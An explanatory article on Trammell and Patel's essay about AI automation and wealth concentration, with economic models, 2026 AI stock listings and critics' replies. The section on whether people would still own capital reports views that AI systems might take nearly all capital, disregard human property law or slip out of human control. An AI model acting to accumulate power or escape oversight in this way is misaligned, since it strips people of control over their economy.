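# "Capital in the 22nd Century": Trammell and Patel on automation and the concentration of wealth

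## The essay and the economics behind it

*Capital in the 22nd Century* is an essay on artificial intelligence and inequality by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 29 December 2025 in Trammell's online newsletter. Trammell is a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, where he studies economic growth and AI, according to Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him about the essay. The title is a response to the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless redistribution or a large shock, such as a war, breaks it up.

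Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that accumulating capital has so far lowered its return and raised wages, so inequality from accumulation alone has corrected itself. Once machines can do all the work, that correction fails and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Without a steeply progressive, worldwide tax on capital, almost everything would then end up with the people who were richest when the machines took over the work, or with those of their heirs who save most and invest for the long run. When Patel recommended the essay to readers, he wrote of the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Trammell and Patel make no claim about when such machines will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards.

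### Piketty's argument

Capital here means everything productive other than labor, such as a barber's chair and scissors, factory equipment, buildings, software, and robots. The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labor share is the rest, which goes to workers. In rich countries the capital share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, though Trammell and Patel note a recent figure of 44 percent for American business outside farming.

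Piketty begins by arguing that the capital of the rich grows faster than everyone else's. The rich save a larger part of their income, and they also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and get into investments that small savers can't reach. Between 1980 and 2010, for instance, American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns on them.

How much concentrated ownership of capital affects income inequality depends on capital's share of total income. Trammell and Patel use carrots as a comparison. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this has almost no effect on the distribution of income because carrots bring in so little of it. Capital brings in a lot, so concentrated ownership matters, but that concentration will keep widening income inequality only if capital's share of income does not fall as capital accumulates.

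Piketty expected the capital share to rise. Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains the mechanism in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (2019). In the long run, the stock of capital, measured in years of output, equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 12 percent of output and the economy grows at 3 percent, capital settles at four years of output. If growth slows to 1 percent, capital climbs to twelve years. The capital share is this number times the rate of return, so in this example, where capital triples relative to output, the share rises as long as the return falls by less than two thirds.

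Trammell and Patel describe Piketty as holding that inequality grows indefinitely until a shock resets it, but unlimited inequality is more their thesis than his. He later wrote, in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), that the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate amplifies wealth inequality, while bad investments, large families and other accidents keep it at a finite, though possibly very high, level. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the richest 1 percent's share of all wealth from roughly 20–30 percent to 50–60 percent.

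### What happens when capital piles up

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written s below. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when s is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

Suppose s is constant, and let K be capital and L labor. If K/L rises by 1 percent, the return on capital falls by 1/s percent relative to the wage, but owners have 1 percent more capital per unit of labor. The ratio of capital income to labor income is therefore proportional to (K/L) raised to the power (s−1)/s, so it rises with K/L if s is greater than 1 and falls if s is less than 1.

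Start with a capital share of one third, so that capital income is half of labor income, and multiply capital per worker by 100 with technology unchanged. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1. The income ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.005, and the capital share to about 0.5 percent. If s is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and the share to about 83 percent. The same production function also gives output, wages and returns, here as multiples of their starting values:

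| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 83% | 16 | 4 | 0.4 |

In the top row, owners hold a hundred times as much capital as before, but their total income from it is about 2 percent of what it was. Trammell and Patel compare this self-correction to oasis owners digging new wells until the desert is a swamp and nobody will pay for water. In the bottom row, total capital income has risen fortyfold. Wages have risen too, by a factor of four, so workers are richer even though their share of all income has fallen to a sixth.

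### Has the elasticity been below one?

Trammell and Patel's first piece of evidence is the long stability of the capital share. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, recounts that in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called it "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics, and that Robert Solow was already doubting it in 1958. Trammell and Patel say this stability would be a coincidence if capital and labor were substitutes, but that if each needs the other, spending on the two grows in step, as it does for left and right shoes.

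This is weak evidence on its own, because an elasticity of exactly one would also hold the share fixed, and an elasticity of 0.5 fits the record only if technology has kept multiplying what each worker can do, so that effective capital has not grown much faster than effective labor. Trammell and Patel believe technology has done this. Most innovation saves labor, and they take this as a sign that labor is the bottleneck, following a 2003 paper by Daron Acemoglu. With a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors would focus on the robots.

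Direct estimates are stronger evidence, though they are less consistent than the essay suggests. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected a value of one. They also wrote that economists disagree on the number, and that estimates vary mainly because studies model technology differently. In *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) gathered 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and for choices of data and method.

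A rising capital share can come from more capital or from technology that favors capital, and economists can't distinguish the two from the time series alone. Raval shows this with data on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. He estimates an elasticity of 1.9 if he assumes that technology favored neither capital nor labor, but 0.56 if he lets that bias change at a constant rate, with a margin of error from 0.05 to just above one.

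Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, got around the problem by comparing American plants facing different local wages. To isolate wage differences not caused by the plants' own technology, they used, among other things, the local climate, which draws workers to a place regardless of what its factories make. They found an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second range is higher because more expensive labor also shifts sales toward plants that use more capital. This is probably the best single piece of evidence on the question, but it covers only manufacturing, and the figure moves closer to one when they let the available technology respond to wages. The main recent estimate above one is 1.25, which Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman based on differences across countries in how fast capital goods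 got cheaper.

Trammell and Patel's last argument is about growth. When s is above one, the return on capital never falls below a certain floor, however much capital there is. If that floor is high enough, capital-driven growth is possible: machines can keep building more machines without more labor or better technology, and each invention permanently speeds up growth. The leading economies have instead grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

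The strength of this argument depends on how far above one s is. In the example above, with s at 2, the floor is a third of the starting return. With s at 1.3, the bottom of the range Piketty proposed, the floor is under 3 percent, so capital alone could sustain almost no growth and history would look much as it does. The argument is therefore stronger evidence against a high elasticity than against Piketty's.

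### Britain, France and the price of houses

Piketty could point to a real anomaly in the middle of the 20th century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before the First World War or today. If capital and labor were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped.

Trammell and Patel call this Piketty's only evidence for an elasticity above one, which slightly understates its strength. Raval finds the same pattern in Germany and the United States. In all four countries, the ratio of capital to output and the capital share both fell up to 1950 and both rose from 1980 to 2010. From the relationship between the two, he estimates an elasticity of 1.34, within Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6.

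The essay offers several possible explanations for the dip that are consistent with capital and labor being complements. Both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. Consumers may have shifted toward goods that take less capital to make. And after wartime destruction, the countries had workers and know-how but too few machines, so a first round of rebuilding could add capital without making it much less useful. Trammell and Patel do not test these explanations.

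Matthew Rognlie's reply, *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), is more fundamental because it concerns what the data measure. It starts with depreciation, which Piketty subtracts from capital income and nearly all other estimates leave in. Suppose a machine earns 10 percent a year and loses 5 percent to wear. If its earnings fall to 9 percent, a drop of a tenth, the owner's net return falls from 5 percent to 4, a drop of a fifth. The same technology therefore has a lower elasticity when measured Piketty's way. Raval converts Piketty's 1.3–1.6 to the usual basis and gets 1.7–2.1, against a median of 0.54 in the 44 published estimates he compiled.

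The other problem is that Piketty measures capital at market value. When a building's rent and price go up together, capital and capital income both rise without anyone having accumulated anything. Rognlie finds that national wealth in eight rich countries rose between 1970 and 2010 by an average of 223 percent of a year's income, but by only 35 percent without capital gains. (Piketty and his co-author Gabriel Zucman prefer a calculation that counts research spending as saving, which gives capital gains a smaller role.) Housing accounts for most of the rise in wealth. Its share of national income grew by 3.4 percentage points over the same years, while the share going to all other capital shrank by 1.9 points.

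Trammell and Patel cite Rognlie as arguing that, properly measured, capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in Britain and France during the 20th century. But Rognlie's note mostly covers 1970 to 2010 and averages over eight countries. Raval's figures fit the claim better. They show that, excluding capital gains, capital rose relative to output in Britain, France and Germany between 1910 and 1950 while the capital share fell, which removes most of the anomaly.

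By 2016, Piketty had partly changed his position. He wrote that an elasticity above one was not his favored reading of the evidence, and that he preferred an account with several sectors, in which real estate prices and bargaining power are major factors. He added: "Maybe robots and high capital-labor substitution will be important in the future." The disagreement about the past is narrower than the essay's subtitle suggests by calling him simply wrong.

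### Baumol or Jevons

All these estimates describe machines that need people. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so returns fall as hammers multiply. A robot that can swing the hammer adds a worker as well as a tool. In the limiting case, where robots and workers are interchangeable, output depends on their combined number. A shortage of labor then never limits the use of more robots, and the capital share approaches one as they multiply.

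Trammell and Patel name the two possible outcomes after economists. William Baumol observed that spending shifts toward activities whose productivity grows more slowly, because their relative cost keeps rising. In a "Baumol" outcome, AI raises productivity more than anything before it, but some important goods still need people. Demand for labor soars, AI services level off or shrink as a share of spending, and labor's share of income may even rise. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In a "Jevons" outcome, robots likewise stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income approaches 100%.

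The essay's conclusion therefore depends on automation leaving no important bottleneck, which takes more than very capable AI. Trammell and Patel added a definition of "full automation" on 9 January 2026, eleven days after publication. Under this definition, machines must be able to provide everything people buy, or at least a close substitute for it, and there must also be plenty of capital. Labor would then be unnecessary for producing the things people value, though people might still work, and their wages might be very high.

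The definition allows for human performers, as long as buyers do not rapidly shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful. This condition comes close to assuming that the elasticity is above one, and engineering results cannot show whether it would hold, because that depends on buyers' tastes.

The essay cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for machines being able to do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. By late 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when advanced AI will arrive, was forecasting much earlier dates than that median. These dates refer only to when machines will be able to do the work, and abundant capital would still take time to build.

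## The authors' case that wealth would concentrate without limit

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow in two steps. First, people's income comes to depend on how much capital they own, and capital is already distributed far more unequally than income. Then some fortunes keep growing faster than others, so the gap never stops widening.

### Income follows ownership

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but replaced it on 6 January 2026 after the UBS report they had used went offline.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. According to Federal Reserve figures reported by Herbst (2026) in *Fourteen to One*, the richest 1 percent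 held 32.5 percent of the country's wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the most since the series began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3 percent.

If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that held all the capital, each person's share of capital income would equal their share of wealth. As capital's share of total income approached 100%, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

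But people own different kinds of capital, and the kind most likely to gain from automation is the most concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. To get a Gini from these numbers, line up households from poorest to richest and draw a curve showing how much of all stock the households up to each point own together. The Gini is one minus twice the area under that curve. If stock is spread evenly within each group, the area splits into four strips:

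| Group | Width | Height at start and end | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0.50 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Next 40% | 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.0160 |
| Next 9% | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.46 | 0.0239 |
| Top 1% | 0.01 | 0.46 to 1 | 0.0073 |

The areas add up to 0.0497, so the Gini is 0.90. Treating stock as evenly spread within each group can only make ownership look more equal than it is, so 0.90 is a minimum. Trammell and Patel deny in a footnote that it is a minimum, but they also think the true figure is well above 0.9. Ownership of young private companies is even more concentrated.

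The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A modest house gives its owner little share in the growth of an automated economy because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy. The very rich won't bid up the price of a family home outside Kansas City, as they might for the world's most beautiful beach. The land isn't worth much in itself, since the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The value comes from an aging building and from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. Their argument about location is weaker, since people may want to live near friends and restaurants whether or not they have jobs there. But even a house that holds its value becomes a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy.

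### Why the gap would keep growing

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no good or bad luck, all fortunes would grow at the same speed. Inequality would stay at some very high level, and Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.95 as an example. Inequality keeps rising only if some fortunes persistently grow faster than others.

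For someone who lives entirely off capital, wealth grows at the rate of return times the fraction of income saved. At a return of 10 percent, an owner who saves 90 percent of her income gets 9 percent growth a year, and one who saves 40 percent gets 4 percent. If they start with equal fortunes, after a century the first owner's has grown about 5,500-fold and the second's about 50-fold, a 110-fold difference. After two centuries the difference is 12,000-fold, though the slower saver has also become much richer. The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates, since growth of 5 percent against 4 produces only a 2.6-fold difference in a century.

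The argument doesn't depend on the rich continuing to save more than the poor, because people who keep saving more than others, for any reason, eventually become the rich. In Patel's June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, Imas objected that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. He said past industrialists wanted admiration and went on to build libraries. Patel answered that a few exceptions would be enough, because their part of the economy would outgrow the rest, and Imas said he had no reply. Trammell added that such exceptions have always existed, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

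Wealthier investors would also earn higher returns, which would widen the gap further. Some investments have a fixed cost, such as the research needed to judge a company. If the research costs $100,000, that is 10% of a $1 million investment but only 0.01% of a $1 billion one. Companies also tend to grow fastest while they are young and private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The public has some indirect access, for example through shares in a listed company such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

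Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent at the time of the essay. Economists mainly attribute the rise to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find it hard to value a secret technology, and explaining it to them may destroy its value. Large investors can do their own research, so they will pay more than the public would. Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue as technology advances, though they acknowledge that AI might make such companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool.

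### Heirs, trusts and the Kelly rule

Today, a founder who starts with little money can become richer than the heirs to old fortunes, which limits how far inequality compounds across generations. Trammell and Patel think this would end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because those systems would be capital that somebody already owned.

Wages also let each new generation save and build wealth without inheriting it, and the capital that older people have accumulated raises those wages. Once income from work is small relative to income from capital, a child's place in the wealth distribution depends on how much wealth the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on, and a family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it from wages.

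Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that pay heirs an income but prevent them from spending the fortune quickly. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would gain too. American law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher. But legislatures can undo such arrangements. Most Western countries abolished fee tails, which tied estates to a family line, one to two centuries ago.

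Preserving a fortune used to be hard even for a disciplined trust. In the June interview, Patel asked why the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything, and suggested that they had no easy way to make their wealth grow with the economy. Index funds, which hold a slice of every large listed company, did not exist, and most of the later value came from a small fraction of the assets available a century ago. Index funds help small savers keep up, but they also make an old fortune much easier to preserve.

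How fast a fortune grows depends on how it is invested as well as on how much its owners save. An investor who follows the Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. Suppose she can repeat indefinitely a bet that pays as much as she stakes and that she wins 60 percent of the time. Under the rule, she stakes 20 percent of her wealth each round, and her wealth grows by about 2 percent a round. If she stakes 40 percent, it slowly shrinks, because a 40 percent loss followed by a 40 percent gain leaves her with 84 percent of what she had. Staking everything gives the highest average outcome but a 99.4 percent chance of ruin within ten rounds.

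If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who invest close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with almost everything, given enough time. Trammell and Patel therefore argue that starting out rich and saving a lot would not be enough. The eventual winners would also have to stay close to the rule and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Piketty expected bad luck and large families to keep inequality finite. Inequality would grow without limit only if these protections outweighed such accidents for centuries, which nobody has yet managed.

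### Why poor countries would stop catching up

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They can import existing equipment and methods and put underused workers to better use, while rich countries have to invent new technology to grow. Once machines can replace workers, a large workforce no longer attracts capital. Following a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it starts with. A country that starts with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have about a tenth of the income per person, even as both grew.

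Natural resources would help some places, such as the Gulf states, where American companies already build data centers because of the oil. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Imas was less sure that poor countries would fall behind. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, he said, companies in Nigeria could use much the same AI as companies anywhere else. He compared this to mobile banking, which became more common in Nigeria than in Germany. Access to AI would raise living standards, but it would close the income gap only if Nigerians owned much of the capital AI runs on. Trammell recommended that poor countries buy into the world's AI supply chain now, through a sovereign wealth fund or by subsidizing their citizens'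 purchases of shares. With high returns and falling prices for machine-made goods, even small savings could buy a great deal, but they would not change a country's relative position much unless it saved more than rich countries did.

### The listings of 2026

Trammell and Patel's example of a closed market was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They wrote that an American could not put retirement savings directly into it, but the sultan of Oman could. This was out of date within six months, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI and then listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion, and AP's *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) put Musk's fortune at $1.1 trillion, citing Forbes. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude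 models, went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

Trammell and Patel argued that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would see little point in going public to raise "everyone else's nickels". That may be true, but for now AI gives companies a reason to go public because it requires so much money. Musk said SpaceX was going public to pay for its plans, which include data centers in space.

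Listing makes it much easier for ordinary savers to own part of a company. Choe (2026), in *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO*, explained that Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq 100 index within weeks, after which funds that track the index would automatically buy its shares for their savers. The broader S&P 500 requires at least twelve months of trading first. Anthropic also expected to sell up to 20 percent of the offered shares to individual investors, compared with the usual 5 to 10 percent. The company was worth over $1 trillion, and the whole offering was less than a tenth of it, so these investors would have received less than 2 percent of the company.

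They received even less control, because Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes and Musk controls SpaceX through a special class of shares. Neither listing benefits people who own no stock, a group that made up 42 percent of Americans in 2022.

Most of the gains so far had also gone to people who owned shares before the listing. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and the public offer price was $83, more than 28 times as much. By the end of the first day, investors who bought at the offer price were up 17 percent, while those who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, were down 13 percent. At the closing price, the staff's options and other shares were worth over $270 billion, and each founder had more than $20 billion. Herbst cites a chart by the financier Steven Rattner in which the combined stakes of founders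 and staff total $433 billion, compared with $432 billion for the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families. The stock fell 8.5 percent the next day, which brought the value of those stakes below the households' total wealth.

The public shared indirectly in some of the earlier gains. Amazon and Alphabet, both listed companies, together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, according to Marketplace's *Who will score big from Anthropic's IPO?* (2026), and venture capital firms often invest for pension funds and university endowments. Anthropic is also an extremely successful startup, and employees of failed startups hold worthless options.

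These gains support the claim that fast growth in private hands concentrates wealth within a generation. They are poor evidence that all wealth will end up in old fortunes, because much of the money went to founders and employees whom Anthropic was paying for their work. Trammell and Patel expect AI to end this kind of turnover in who is rich, but it was still strong in 2026.

Trammell had already softened the private-markets argument in the June interview. He said that private companies made up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list before long. He guessed that buying a slice of the whole economy would keep getting easier. Imas added that it matters who profits from AI. Most of the gains will go to the companies that use AI, and so to index fund investors, if it turns out like electricity, but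 a few owners will keep them if it turns out like social media. The private-markets argument is therefore weaker than it looked in December 2025, but the case for continuing divergence doesn't depend on it, because differences in saving are enough.

### Would people still own the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, a reply from the week the essay appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from its premises but points out that several of them are unstated: that people survive and remain the main holders of capital, that they make sensible investment decisions even when machines are better at reasoning, and that others respect their property at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

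Mowshowitz doubts that these conditions would hold. He thinks that if the law lets AI systems own property, they will be the best investors and end up with nearly all of it, and that if the law forbids it, an economy run by AI systems will have trouble functioning. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees no reason for a superintelligent AI to care about human property law and compares relying on that law to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea.

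Jan Kulveit, a co-author of work on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. In a comment under the essay, he argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that investors can't simply buy a slice of all of it, and that AI systems would know better than people what to buy. His argument extends Trammell and Patel's point about private markets from small investors to all of humanity.

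Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey human owners and the property law of 2025. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he calls a loss of human control more realistic. Otherwise, he expects people's ideas about property to change considerably as goods become abundant. The second possibility is less of a problem for the essay, which predicts extreme inequality only if societies choose not to redistribute.

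Patel replies that the claim only describes what happens if ownership still means something. That is a fair defense of the reasoning, and the condition is not absurd. If people keep control of AI systems, the systems could invest skillfully without owning the wealth they manage, as a good fund manager does with clients' money.

But the reply turns the essay's main conclusion, that almost everything goes to whoever is richest at the transition, from a forecast into a claim about what happens if human ownership survives. Someone who gives human ownership a one in ten chance of surviving should give that concentration of wealth at most a one in ten chance, and should discount the essay's advice to start accumulating early in the same way.

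The mechanisms in the essay also make the condition harder to satisfy. They favor owners who are patient, save almost everything, invest without emotion and never break a commitment, and an AI system fits that description better than any human family. Trammell and Patel note that AI systems may find it easier to commit to a policy, and Patel argued in the June interview that selection would favor AI systems, or companies that include them, whose main drive is to grow. The law might still put every asset in a human name, but human ownership of a trust means very little if AI managers run it forever and no living person may spend its money.

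## Whether wages would keep a large share of income

Trammell and Patel predict that labor's share of income would approach zero, even if wages rose. Critics give two main reasons to expect labor to keep a substantial share. Capital may stop accumulating before income from it far exceeds income from work, and people may keep paying for human work.

### Whether capital would keep accumulating

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that capital's share would rise if machines could easily replace workers. But he argues that it could rise from 30 percent to 70 percent and stop there. For the share to approach 100 percent, people would have to keep adding capital forever, which they will do only while it is profitable.

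A machine has to earn enough to cover the value it loses each year plus the return its owner requires to save rather than spend. So capital grows without limit only if one more unit always adds more than this to output, however much capital already exists. Albrecht puts the return savers require at 3 to 5 percent a year. Depreciation could be much larger, because AI hardware loses value when a better model comes out as well as when it wears out. If wear and obsolescence together reduce the hardware's value by 30 percent a year and savers require 3 percent, one more unit must add over 33 percent of its value to output each year.

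Albrecht describes three possible outcomes. In Scenario A, which matches the past, machines and workers complement each other, the return on capital drops to the hurdle, and capital's share stays at 30 to 40 percent. In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily but the return still eventually falls to the hurdle, so capital's share settles at perhaps 50 to 70 percent. In Scenario C, the return stays above the hurdle forever and labor's share goes to zero. He objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to Scenario C. He argues that even an economy that ends up in Scenario C would spend a long time in something like Scenario B.

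Scenario C requires more than an elasticity above one. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital never falls below a third of its starting level. That floor would reach the hurdle only if capital started at a return of 99 percent a year.

But the hurdle is less of an obstacle than it looks, because this calculation counts obsolescence only as a cost. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value in a year because an equally good new one costs 30 percent less, the next investor gets the same computing power for 70 cents on the dollar and earns a higher return. Suppose the floor is 5 percent at today's prices. If all machines became 30 percent cheaper every year, the floor would pass 33 percent within six years, and accumulation would never have to stop. If progress ended instead, obsolescence would end too, and the hurdle would drop to about 8 percent, counting the 5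 percent Albrecht suggests for physical wear. (He separately allows that robots could make capital cheaper to install, but he caps that gain.)

Progress does not make land cheaper in this way, and Albrecht is right that a shortage of land could stop capital from growing. But land counts as capital here, so the shortage would enrich landowners, and workers would not necessarily get more.

Albrecht's argument is stronger when it concerns the transition. The day after he published, Trammell and Patel added their definition of full automation, which assumes that capital is already abundant. Their conclusion therefore applies to an economy that is already past anything like Scenario B, and they don't say how long it would take to get there.

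Even if machines and workers were perfect substitutes, labor's share would vanish only as machines multiplied or improved. Albrecht mistakenly argues that labor would then be worthless however much capital existed, and so could lose its whole share without any growth in capital. Suppose output is AK + BL, where each of K machines produces A and each of L workers produces B. One more worker always adds B, so the wage stays at B however many machines there are. Labor's share is BL/(AK + BL), which is 50 percent when machines and workers produce equal amounts and 1 percent when machines produce 99 times as much.

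Albrecht reasons that if robots were 1 percent cheaper than workers, firms would switch entirely to robots, but workers could keep their jobs by accepting 1 percent less pay. If competition also made the goods 1 percent cheaper, they could buy as much as before. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues more broadly in *Taxation in a strong AI world*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, that real wages rise when AI makes services much cheaper. Someone whose pay falls by 20 percent while prices halve can buy 60 percent more.

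Cowen also imagines an owner who can produce the whole world's output with a single watt of energy. The owner would make no profit by hoarding that output, so prices would have to fall until other people could buy it. Cowen concludes that most of the returns would probably not stay with capital. His argument is good evidence that many people would benefit as consumers, but weak evidence that labor would keep its share of income, because the buyers could pay with income from their own capital. He also expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable, so a worker's wage might buy less of that housing even as it bought more of everything else.

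### Paying for people

People value some goods, such as concerts, partly because a person provides them. Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods. If demand for them is strong enough, labor could keep a large share of income even when machines can do everything else.

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that "humans will still want humans". He expects people to prefer human lovers to robots, and he expects courtship and status to support their own economy, because machine-made gifts would impress nobody. He also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable. He notes that farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 percent now, and that the jobs that replaced it paid far better. He thinks Trammell and Patel assume that envy would survive in a world of plenty, and argues that if it does, people's desire for one another should survive too.

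This is a good argument that people would still have work, but a much weaker one that labor would keep its share of income. Former farm workers found better jobs because machines could not do those jobs. Thompson's favorite example, podcasting, also lets one person serve millions of listeners, so a few stars could collect most of the money. Trammell points out that if only top entertainers kept the labor share up, ordinary workers' share of income would still shrink almost to nothing.

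Alex Imas has in mind a much larger category, which he calls the relational sector, made up of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being involved. He thinks performers are the wrong example. A doctor fills out insurance forms and calls drug companies as well as talking to patients. If machines did everything except give the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients would pay extra for a person to do that, the job would belong to the relational sector. *What will be scarce?* (2026), his essay, opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Coffee is easy to automate, so the case suggests that customers want something besides the drink, though it is only one company's experience with the machines of the 2020s.

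Imas has also run an experiment on whether people value human work for its own sake, which he described in Patel's June 2026 interview. Participants stated how much they would pay for an art print, with real money involved and an incentive to answer honestly. The experimenters told some that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and they also varied whether it was the only copy or one of 500. When there was only one copy, participants would pay much more for the human-made print than for the AI-made one. With 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human-made print than when it was the only copy, but the number of copies made no difference to what they would pay for the AI-made one. Imas concludes that buyers of the single print were paying partly for a connection with the artist.

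The premium may not extend to work that is easy to copy. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (January 2025), Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to assess a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. Text can be copied endlessly, so this result fits what Imas found for the 500 prints. Together, the two experiments support Imas's example of a doctor, who sees one patient at a time, more than Thompson's example of a podcaster. Neither experiment measures how the premium would change if people became a hundred times richer.

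### How a mild taste could be enough

The best argument for a high labor share comes from Trammell himself, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which Forethought published in March. He supposes that people get satisfaction, or utility, from machine-made goods K and human work L according to

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

The taste for human work here is not strong, since machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human work at most 1. People could live well without any human work.

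Prices in a market are proportional to marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Otherwise buyers could do better by moving some of their spending. The marginal utility is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Multiplying each by its quantity gives relative spending on the two. In the table, L stays at 1 while machine-made goods multiply:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Spending on them | Spending on human work | Labor share | Wage, in machine-made goods |
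|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 29% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, people have twice as many machine-made goods, but an extra one is worth about 150 times less, so total spending on them falls sharply. Human work then takes a larger share of spending because it is the only thing people don't already have in excess, not because it has become more enjoyable. The same happens whenever the utility from machine-made goods rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling, however high.

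Wages rise from each row of the table to the next, even from the first to the second, where labor's share of income drops from 29 to 9 percent. So a falling share in this economy would not mean that workers were getting poorer or that the share would keep falling.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. Suppose the average person has 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human work. Someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget then buys no human work, while the very richest spend about five sixths of their money on it. Making everyone richer can therefore raise labor's share of income as well.

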